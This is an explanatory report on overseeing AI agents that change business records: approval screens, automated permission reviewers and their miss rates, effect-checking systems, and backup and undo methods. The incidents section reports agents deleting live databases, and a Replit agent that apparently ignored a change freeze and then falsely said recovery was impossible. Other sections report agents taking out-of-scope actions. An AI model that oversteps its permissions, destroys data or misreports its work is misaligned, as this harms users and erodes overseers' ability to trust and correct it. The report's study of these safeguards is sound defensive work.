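| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

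Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its stated confidence was worse at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. A correct verdict from Sonnet 5 had a higher confidence than a wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4, so a confidence threshold removed more of Sonnet 5's mistakes. GLM-5.2's estimated reliability was just above the target, but 375 cases were too few to rule out a true value well below it, which is why the lower bound matters.

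The gap in review rates depends on the reliability target. At a target of 80%, Sonnet 5 needed a review rate of 41.6% and GPT-5.4 needed 59.2%. At 71%, the rates were 12.0% and 12.5%, and GPT-5.4 failed to qualify. Some systems also produce only a few different confidence levels, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, but Qwen needed a review rate of 61.9% compared with MiniMax's 33.9% because its nearest usable threshold made it more reliable than the target required.

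A bigger weakness is that Chatrath and colleagues assumed a person would resolve 90% of the reviewed cases correctly, without measuring it. If the figure is 80%, a person must review 41.6% of Sonnet 5's cases, 68.8% of GPT-5.4's, and every case for nine of the 16 systems.

The main results also count only whether the verdict was right, but in 21.9% of runs the agent's process had a disqualifying fault. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, average review across all systems and targets rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, Sonnet 5 then needed 41.6% review and GPT-5.4 needed 46.9%, which roughly halves the gap between them. Both are described as "undeployable" under this definition in the paper's text, but both qualify in its results. Two Gemini Flash models went from about 38% review to 100%, so counting corrupt successes as failures can eliminate the entire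 reduction in review.

The agents in this study judged records but didn't change them, so the results don't measure the harm that changes could cause. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* makes the same distinction between evidence that an agent analyses well and evidence that it can safely act alone. Accuracy of 76% would also be far too low for a shop issuing refunds.

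The shop could still adapt the method, because READY allows an extra limit on losses, so that one $400 mistake can count for more than several small ones. But approving or rejecting a refund changes what the agent does next, so the shop would have to run or simulate each review policy instead of applying different thresholds to stored runs. Chatrath and colleagues leave large tests of that kind to future work.

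### Corrections and approvals as evidence

READY needs cases with known answers. A shop in the approval stage has its reviewers' decisions instead, and two other rules use those.

The first comes from Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*. They divide an agent's work on one skill into windows with a fixed number of outputs, and calculate the share that a person had to correct. The agent moves up a level only if:

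- the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier
- the rate is also below a fixed limit
- enough outputs reach a minimum quality score, where a validated scorer exists
- a person explicitly authorises the move, and the system records it

Under the first condition, an agent that needed no corrections in either window would never be promoted, because it can't improve on zero. The rule also doesn't account for the size of the window. If the shop used windows of 20 refunds, a window without corrections would still be compatible with a true correction rate of 14%. Weber and Taneja's pilot measured the quality of an agent's answers on 40 to 60 prompts per condition and did not test the promotion rule.

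A low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting known errors to find out. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, they also track how long each reviewer takes, how often that reviewer rejects something, and whether they open the evidence. Signs of trouble include approvals within seconds and no rejections in three months.

Jarmak's rule keeps several counts for each action class, because an approval rate alone can hide most of an agent's mistakes. Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds under $50:

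| Reviewer's decision | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Approved unchanged, and the refund stood | 891 |
| Approved unchanged, but staff later reversed the refund | 9 |
| Approved after the reviewer corrected the amount | 60 |
| Rejected | 40 |

The approval rate is 96%, the unmodified approval rate is 90%, and the modification rate is 6%. Staff rolled back 1% of the refunds that reviewers approved unchanged. If the reviewers' corrections and rejections were right, 109 of the 1,000 proposals were wrong, so the agent would have been wrong about 11% of the time without review. In Jarmak's example, a reviewer corrects the date range or target of every database query before approving it. The approval rate is 100%, but the agent would repeat the same error without review.

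The approval rate also depends on which proposed actions the shop counts. If it counts only refunds that went ahead, it leaves out the 40 rejections and the rate becomes 100%. If it combines refunds with address changes, the combined rate can stay steady while one of the two gets worse. If unmodified approvals and rollbacks rise together, reviewers are probably checking less carefully.

Jarmak found a proposal to reduce review of an agent once reviewers approve about 95% of its actions unchanged, but found no measurements to support it. Jarmak recommends that the team first decide how large a rise in failures would be unacceptable, then estimate how many cases it needs to detect one. If serious failures are too rare to measure this way, the team can't use an action class's record to justify reducing review, even if that record has no failures. Reviewers should also be able to predict which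 records an action will affect and explain how to undo it. This advice is reasoned but has little evidence behind it, because Jarmak cites one practitioner's article and one controlled study, and hasn't tested the rule as a whole.

### Why the first good day is a bad time to promote

The shop fixed its sample at 1,000 requests in advance. Teams often watch a dashboard instead and release the agent when the number looks good, as *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) points out. Checking repeatedly gives a bad agent many chances to pass by luck.

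Suppose an agent fails too often to be promoted but has a 5% chance of passing the test on any one day's cases. If the shop tests each day's cases separately and promotes the agent at the first pass, the chance of a wrong promotion is 51% within two weeks and 79% within 30 days. Any rule that checks separate windows in turn has this weakness, including the one in *The Digital Apprentice*. Pooling all the cases so far slows the growth of this risk but doesn't stop it. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee when the decision to stop testing depends on the data.

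A sequential test lets the shop look as often as it likes. One version works like a series of bets against the claim that at least 1% of refunds are harmful. The shop picks a lower rate that it hopes is true, say 0.2%, and keeps a running score:

1. Start at 1.
2. After each clean refund, multiply the score by 0.998 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.008.
3. After each harmful refund, multiply it by 0.002 ÷ 0.01, or 0.2.
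4. Promote the agent if the score reaches 20.

If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 1:

0.99 × (0.998 ÷ 0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1

So the score has no tendency to grow on average, and at higher rates it tends to shrink. A result that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that the score has at most a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of ever reaching 20, no matter when the shop stops. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same principle to test AI models. The general name for a score of this kind is an "e-process".

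The agent needs 373 clean refunds in a row to reach a score of 20, compared with 299 in a test whose length the shop fixed in advance. Each harmful refund adds about 200 clean ones to the requirement. The shop could lower the requirement to 299 by betting that the harm rate is zero, but then a single harmful refund would permanently reduce the score to zero.

The 5% guarantee depends on the risk being at least 1% on each refund, whatever happened on the earlier ones. If the agent instead has a 1% chance of a fault that affects every refund, and otherwise has no fault, the average harm rate is still 1%, but the agent will pass 99% of the time. The test also can't be used to monitor the agent after promotion. The software for *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* is designed to keep a certificate in force once granted, and in one check it did so through 340 failures in a row.

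### Stopping and demoting an agent

Demotion needs its own rule, which should require less evidence than promotion, because sending a good agent back to review takes some staff time, while leaving a bad one unreviewed damages records. In *The Digital Apprentice*, the system demotes an agent automatically when its correction rate passes a limit or its cases become too unfamiliar. To be promoted again, the agent must meet the full promotion rule and receive a new authorisation.

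Correction rates are a poor basis for deciding whether an agent that already works alone may do more without review. People find fewer mistakes when they look at fewer cases, so the rate can fall while the agent gets worse. The shop should keep checking the canary's refunds, or a random sample once there are too many to check them all.

For a canary of 100 refunds a day, with every refund checked, the shop might stop the agent after one payment to an unverified caller, and go back to approving each refund beforehand after two harmful refunds in a day. At a harm rate of 0.2%, the two-refund rule would be triggered by chance about once every two months. At 2%, it would have a 60% chance of being triggered on any given day. That many false alarms seems acceptable for detecting the higher harm rate so quickly.

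Someone also needs the power to stop the agent without waiting for a trigger. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, requires every canary to have a stated stop condition and a stated authority to stop it. The shop could let anyone on shift stop the agent but only the head of customer service restart it. A waiting period before promoting the agent again would keep it from switching back and forth between levels.

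The fallback also has to work. Weber and Taneja's scripts can't take over any cases until a check confirms that the older method still runs. The shop's older method is its staff, who can easily go back to approving 100 refunds a day. They couldn't go back to approving 10,000 a day if the shop had let most of its reviewers go.

### What happens to the evidence after a change

A promotion applies only to the version of the agent that earned it. A new model, prompt or tool can change how the agent handles any case, so its earlier track record may no longer describe it. *Soei* (2026) proposes automatically demoting a coding agent if a model upgrade pushes one of its measures past the limit.

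Not every change requires new runs. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| What changed | What the team does |
|---|---|
| The reliability target, or the assumed cost or accuracy of review | Recalculates from the existing results |
| The definition of success | Grades the stored runs again, if the logs contain everything the new definition needs |
| The agent, its tools or software, or the mix of cases | Runs the agent again and repeats the whole procedure |

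The third row covers changes the shop didn't make. If fraudsters start targeting small refunds, the agent is the same, but its record comes from a different mix of callers than it now handles.

Lonkar sets out four states for a new version. The method is for updates that agents write for themselves, but it would suit a supplier's new model too:

1. **Candidate.** The team freezes the new version.
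2. **Audit-passed.** On fresh cases, the version improves on a main goal by a useful amount, doesn't fall too far on any protected ability, and passes every mandatory check, such as limits on its permissions.
3. **Canary.** The version handles a limited share of the work. It may not modify itself, because any modified version is a new candidate.
4. **Committed.** The version replaces the old one after meeting criteria set before the canary began.

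A version that fails the audit does not advance to the next stage. If a version fails the canary, the team restores the old one, though that doesn't recover money already paid.

Lonkar compares protected abilities with a fixed reference version as well as the previous one. Otherwise, if each update may score one percentage point lower than the last, ten updates could lower the score by ten points without any of them failing the check.

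The audits need many graded observations, partly because they allow for errors by the automated grader. In Lonkar's planning example, each test of the first update takes about 85,000 observations, and each test of the hundredth about 232,000. The formulas are deliberately cautious, so a more efficient method might need fewer.

In simulations where the grader was much too generous, a gate without the allowance for grader error accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten updates. With the allowance, the gate accepted no harmful updates. But when the cases used to measure the grader's errors were unlike the audit cases, the gate with the allowance accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 series. Lonkar has not tried the method on a real agent.

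Frequent updates also limit what a canary can establish. If the shop changes its model every month, a canary of 100 refunds a day cannot show that any version's harm rate is below about 0.1%.

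## What approval of each write catches

At an approval gate, a person or a program reviews each write before allowing it. How much protection the gate gives depends on what information the reviewer has and how thoroughly the reviewer checks it.

### What the reviewer sees

An approval screen can show the command, the agent's plan, or a preview of the records that would change. Each leaves something out.

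| The screen shows | In the kettle case | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The command | `issue_refund`, order 1042, $40 | Whether the order already has a refund |
| The plan | "Verify the caller, check the policy, refund the kettle" | The amount, and whether the agent keeps to the plan |
| A preview of the changed records | One new $40 refund on order 1042, no other changes | Whether the agent verified the caller |

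Most coding agents show the user a command in the approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In 80, the agent acted without anyone reviewing its actions, often because the user had switched the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session.

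In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much the screen matters. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

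They divided 80 volunteers among four screens and gave each person 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| The screen shows | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool and values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The values, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
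| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The gain from stating the effect could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. Reviewing a log alone takes a lot of work, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also found that people miss small but important errors in long lists of an agent's steps.

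In a test where half the requests were harmful, people approved about a quarter of the harmful ones even with the best screen. Better screens also take longer to read. Reviewing 10,000 refunds a day would take the shop's staff 92 hours at 33 seconds each, compared with 45 hours at 16 seconds.

### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

The largest test of human approval concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked the user to approve each edit and command. In "auto mode", a language model reviews them instead.

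Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the automated reviewer, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Some actions, such as reading files, skip review. For the rest, a quick first check allows most, and the reviewer reasons at length only about those the check flags. When the reviewer blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason so the agent can look for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

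The reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. It doesn't see tool results either, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. But at the shop, a reviewer that couldn't see the result of `look_up_order` couldn't check a $46 refund against the kettle's $40 price.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this reviewer with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the test. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

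The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the full table of their decisions.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

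Requiring approval from both a person and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. In this setting, adding the person would have caught almost nothing that the automated reviewer missed.

People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands over time, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed level. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

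In real use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people approve single commands by reflex, but the figures alone don't establish that. If nearly all commands are harmless, a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and people may reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they spotted a danger. The controlled test is better evidence of habit because the tester should have refused every inserted command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly warns that repeated approvals by software practitioners may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, which is another reason not to promote an agent on its approval rate alone.

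Many users had already chosen to skip some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had consented. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically reviewed ones.

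### How much the study shows

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, wanted to make auto mode the default. It did so for several plans in August, and by November interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In a blog post, the developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people get tired of confirming actions, but points out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

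The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own databases. That probably lowered their detection rate, although knowing they were being evaluated may have raised it. Even if people's detection rate were three times as high on their own systems, it would be about 41%, less than half the automated reviewer's rate.

The 89% is harder to generalise because it applies to commands that Anthropic chose for being clearly dangerous. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, the reviewer missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The tester study also doesn't report how often the reviewer blocked harmless commands, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch 100%. In the earlier test, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions by Anthropic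 staff's agents.

The comparison of flagged sessions is the weakest part. Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, and developers may well have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Those sessions would then have had more chances to damage a live system, whoever reviewed the commands. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, that alone would lower the auto mode percentage.

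People catch more unwanted actions in some conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions, described in plain language. Seven of these, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the user's request. Participants who reviewed every action stopped 59.6% of the actions that overreached. The sessions were short, which left less time to form a habit of approving, and more than a third of the actions overreached, which gave participants more reason to stay alert.

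Yan's other groups show that cutting the number of prompts isn't enough. In one, a model allowed eight routine actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven excessive ones. People still approved 46% of those seven. In another, participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They saw fewer prompts than people who reviewed everything, but approved a larger share of the excessive actions they were asked about (67% versus 40%). That comparison isn't entirely fair, because their "never" rules had already removed some actions they would probably have refused.

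Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. This advice can fit with its results, because a developer who checks one important change a day is doing a different task from a tester answering a 51st prompt. But the study didn't test that kind of review, so it doesn't show how much such a developer would catch. For the shop, the results suggest leaving routine small refunds to an automated check and having staff review a few consequential types of change, with the relevant facts shown to them.

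### Independent tests of automated reviewers

Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that deliberately left the limits of the task unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the changes that went beyond those limits. Over a third of all changes were of kinds that the reviewer didn't examine. Among those it did examine, it missed 70% of the out-of-scope changes and blocked 32% of the legitimate ones.

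*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a November run of the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and on two competitors, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%.

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result, so the reviewers had no way to know about those rules. In one task, for example, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention that limit. Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

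| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Legitimate actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's figure for the original requests is 67% here and 54% in the live runs. The 24 actions are the same in both, but its reviewer gave different verdicts when it reviewed them again.

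Switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help. Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. With the original requests, 91 of 384 runs ended with an out-of-scope change, but with the limits stated, no agent proposed one in another 384 runs. Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, but a real user's instructions often won't be.

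A refund desk has an advantage because its limits are already in a written policy, which the shop can give to both the agent and the reviewer. The shop should also give the reviewer the order record. When Yang and colleagues ran one review procedure with a range of models, stating the limits cut the miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding tool results cut it to 2%.

### Approving the effect instead of the command

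Some harm isn't visible in the command itself. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one software project and source code in another, because a separate file in each project defines what "clean" means. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated environment, records what the command did, and gives the record to a model. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

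They tested it on 102 tasks with harm of this kind, each paired with a harmless task that used the same request and command. Without any approval, 71.6% of the harmful tasks ended in damage, compared with 62.7% with auto mode and 7.8% with Caper. (They ran auto mode's reviewer on an OpenAI model, so this isn't quite the product Anthropic ships.) Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless tasks. When its model had to decide without the report, 17.6% of the harmful tasks ended in damage, and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones.

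In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to databases. The application first states exactly which changes it approves. Their system, EffectMatch, then runs the agent's command inside a transaction, which is a group of changes that the database can still cancel. It compares the actual changes with the approved ones. If they match, the changes become permanent; otherwise, the database undoes all of them.

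They also show why a better reviewer of commands can't solve the problem. They built 38 pairs of cases in which the request was identical but one version had a hidden extra effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, shown only the requests, allowed eight of the 38, which let through eight harmless versions and the eight harmful versions paired with them. Any reviewer, human or automated, that sees only the request can't allow the harmless version without also allowing the harmful one.

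### A 200-customer import

One of their test tasks is to import 200 customers into a database. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent's command runs, a separate program reads the import file and works out the 200 rows that should result, with every value. All other data in the monitored tables must stay the same.
2. EffectMatch checks that it can either observe or block every route by which the command could change something. If it can't, it refuses to run the command.
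3. It locks the monitored tables (11 to 13 of them, depending on the task), records their contents and runs the command in an open transaction.
4. It makes the database carry out any delayed automatic actions, so that their changes appear too.
5. It compares the tables with their earlier contents, and checks the differences against a log of the writes.
6. It confirms that the approval is still valid and unused, then makes the changes permanent or cancels them.

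In one version of the test, a trigger (a small program that runs automatically when data in the database changes) also altered an unrelated table of music genres. The agent's command was correct and the database reported success, but EffectMatch found the extra change and cancelled the import. In other versions, a customer was missing or had the wrong name. Counting the new rows would reveal a missing customer but not a wrong name.

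Zhang and colleagues planted faults like these in 27 runs across three database tasks. EffectMatch cancelled all 27, while a rule that checked only which tables the command wrote to allowed them all. On 12 tasks from shopping, customer support and travel, EffectMatch rejected all 117 incorrect results, and it accepted every correct result in both sets. The check in step 2 added a delay of about 15 milliseconds.

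These perfect scores mainly show that the mechanism works, since a program that already has the right answer should catch any departure from it. The hard part is supplying that answer, and Zhang and colleagues wrote the specifications for these tasks by hand. In a larger test on 206 tasks, the expected results came from earlier correct runs, which a business wouldn't have for a new request. They also tried live agents on six tasks, which showed that EffectMatch can work with real agents. But the agents got every result right, so the test doesn't show how many of their mistakes it would catch.

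A small refund suits the method because the shop can calculate the permitted change from the order and the policy. If staff must approve the change, they should do so before the transaction opens, because its locks would stop other software from updating the same tables while they decided. Step 6 also prevents the duplicate refunds that slow approval can cause, because EffectMatch rejects a write if the records no longer match the ones the approval was based on. The shop would still need its ordering rule for the identity check.

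### Systems that can't hold a write open

This method depends on being able to inspect a change before it becomes permanent, which many systems don't allow.

| Type of system | What a check can do | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Databases with transactions, files that a program replaces in one step, and services that support drafts | Inspect the change, then accept or cancel it | The refunds table |
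| Outside services that the agent can reach only through a controlled gateway, and that recognise repeated requests | Build the request from the approved values, then read back the result | A suitable payment provider |
| Other outside services | Restrict the request and look for evidence afterwards | An email to a courier |

EffectMatch can cancel a bad change only in the systems in the top row. In the others, it can detect a mismatch and stop the agent from continuing, but the change remains. In a test on GitHub, Zhang and colleagues altered the title of a discussion after the agent's edit. In all 40 runs, EffectMatch detected the difference and blocked the next step, but the wrong title stayed in place.

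A refund usually involves more than one of these systems. The shop can cancel a refund record in its database, but that doesn't bring back money the payment provider has already sent, so the shop should check the record before it sends the payment. If the provider's reply then gets lost, the agent must not retry the payment until somebody has confirmed whether the customer was paid.

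## Limiting and undoing damage to records

Approval gates let some harmful writes through, so an organisation also has to limit the damage and be able to undo it. In three well-documented incidents, an AI agent deleted a live database, and the data was recovered only because the agent could not reach every copy.

### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of an app for SaaStr, a community for software founders. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and about as many companies. According to SaaStr, the app used a single database for development and live data, and the agent ignored a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then claimed recovery was impossible, but SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, recovered the data. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already described a rollback that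 covered database changes.

In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services from written descriptions. The agent was supposed to remove some duplicates, but it ran Terraform's delete command with an old file that described the live course platform of DataTalks.Club. The command destroyed a database with two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. Grigorev says in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) that Amazon's support staff found a copy that his own account didn't show. They restored the database 24 hours after the deletion.

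In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, with one request to the hosting company Railway. According to Railway's version of events, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent's access token covered PocketOS's whole account, and the deletion took effect at once and made PocketOS's backups appear unavailable. Railway recovered the data from its own backups, according to Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*.

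Two of these recoveries depended on help from the provider, which customers can't rely on. Another Railway customer lost a volume (a cloud disk) on April 13. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that deletion through that route was immediate and permanent.

### Controls that limit the damage

Each of the usual controls stops some kinds of damage and leaves others.

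| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Kinds of write that the agent never needs | Mistakes in the writes it does need |
| A cap on writes per hour | Mass damage by an agent stuck in a loop | A single write that changes many records |
| Delayed deletion | Permanent loss, if somebody notices in time | Wrong edits, and deletions that nobody notices in time |
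| Transactions | Changes that fail a check before they become final | Mistakes that come to light later |
| Snapshots | Loss of the data as it stood at one moment | Loss of legitimate changes since then |
| Backups under separate credentials | Loss of the data and its backups together | Harm outside the database |

Permissions can be narrower than many people make them. A Railway token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project. A token limited to a test project couldn't have deleted PocketOS's live volume. Replit now connects its agent's sessions to a development database, while the published app uses a separate one. At the shop, the refund agent's credentials could let it add a refund but not delete an order.

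Caps limit the damage from runaway loops. Podala Narasimha recommends limiting an agent's rate of actions and its budget, with a circuit breaker that stops it automatically. Suppose the refund agent gets stuck and pays the same $40 refund every two seconds. It would pay out $72,000 in an hour, but a cap of 50 refunds an hour would hold the loss to $2,000. In the earlier exposure formula, the cap lowers the number of writes before somebody notices. An hourly cap would not have helped PocketOS, because the deletion took one request. The shop therefore also needs a limit on how many records one request can change.

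Delayed deletion would have helped. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its programming interface didn't. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) reports that the programming interface now has the same delay. The delay has to be longer than it takes somebody to notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a table at 6 pm on Friday, a 48-hour window closes on Sunday evening, before the office opens.

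Grigorev also turned on deletion protection, a setting that prevents anyone from deleting the database until it is switched off. He notes that a command can switch it off, so an agent with broad enough credentials could still delete the database.

Transactions, as in the 200-customer import, help only until a write becomes permanent. After that, undoing it takes a saved copy of the data.

A backup is useless if the agent can delete it too, as happened at DataTalks.Club. Jarmak recommends that no credential available to an agent be able to delete, rewrite or replace backups, or shorten how long the system keeps them. The agent may still need to read when the last backup succeeded. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) reports tests of attacks on agents' own files that support this advice. When an attack also destroyed the agent's backups, the files could be restored only from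 storage outside the agent's control.

### Restoring records without losing later work

Restoring a whole snapshot also removes every change people made after it was taken. Suppose the shop takes a snapshot at 2 am, the agent enters a wrong address at 10 am, and staff notice at 4 pm. Restoring the snapshot would fix the address but erase 14 hours of orders.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested two ways to undo an agent's edit to a small text file after somebody else had also edited it. Restoring the saved file erased the second person's edit in all eight tests. A more careful program, which tried to remove only the agent's edit, succeeded in the four tests where the edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, where the edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

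The same approach works for a database row if the shop has saved the old value. Take the earlier run in which the agent replaced a customer's home address with her sister's:

`UPDATE customers SET address = '14 Mill Lane' WHERE id = 'C-318' AND address = '9 Harbour Street'`

The last condition prevents the command from overwriting later changes. If the customer has since moved and staff have entered a third address, the command matches no rows and the new address stays. In Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, such conditional commands restored the old value if the row had not changed since, and otherwise kept the newer value.

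### Compensating actions

The shop needs a compensating action to recover money that has already left its account. Such an action makes up for an earlier one without erasing it. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem described a method called a saga, which splits a long job into steps and pairs each with an action that offsets it. If a later step fails, a program runs the offsetting actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes how researchers have adapted sagas to AI agents.

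| The agent's mistake | What the shop can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Enters a wrong address, which staff notice before anything ships | Write back the saved address | Nothing |
| Pays the $40 refund twice | Ask for $40 back, or charge it again | The customer may refuse or have spent it |
| Emails the wrong delivery date | Send a correction | The customer may have stayed at home for nothing |
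| Emails one customer's order history to another | Apologise, and ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient has read it |

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring something exactly:

- Somebody saved the earlier state in full.
- Whoever has to restore it already has the authority to do so, without needing another person.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

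The address correction in the table meets all three. A duplicate refund fails the last one because the customer has received the money, so the shop can at best compensate for it. The shop should work out the cost of this in advance, including payment fees and losses from the share of customers who won't pay the money back.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) counts a sent email as something that a correction can compensate for, but *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses email as its example of an action with no compensation. Whether a correction is enough depends on what the email contains. It can repair most of the harm from a wrong date, but it can't make a stranger forget a customer's address and what she bought. A correction also can't undo the harm when an agent discloses a private record in a chat.

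Before its agent goes live, the shop should therefore sort the agent's actions by how well it can undo them, and require explicit permission for those it can't. The Model Context Protocol's labels are of limited help because they can't mark an action as compensable. Waghmare and Sufi drafted their own ratings for 536 tools. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115 as irreversible. These ratings are uncertain. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI system's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the drafts, and most of the rest were stricter.

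### Scripted mistakes on four databases

Kaya and colleagues measured how much permissions and recovery tools matter when an agent makes a mistake. They built an imaginary shop in several database engines, the programs that store and retrieve data. Every 50th record in the shop's live data was a protected row, and a program checked those rows after each test. They counted a loss as permanent if the engine's own recovery tools couldn't reverse it.

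The first tests used a script, with no AI, to apply 22 kinds of mistake to four relational database engines, which keep data in linked tables. The mistakes included deleting a table, changing every row at once, and running a clean-up of test data on live data. Some mistakes didn't apply to every engine.

| Engine | Mistakes that caused permanent loss, without a backup | The same, with the vendor's minimum backup |
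|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

The minimum backup was a copy of the data and, on every engine except SQLite, a log of later changes that a program can replay up to the moment before the mistake. The zero losses show that the vendors' instructions work, but they don't measure how much a real shop would lose, because no customer placed an order between the backup and the mistake. SQLite has no log to replay, so a real restore would lose every change made since the last copy.

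A restore can also leave part of the damage in place. When the mistake created a new administrator account on MySQL or MariaDB, that account remained after the restore because the backup covered only the application's data.

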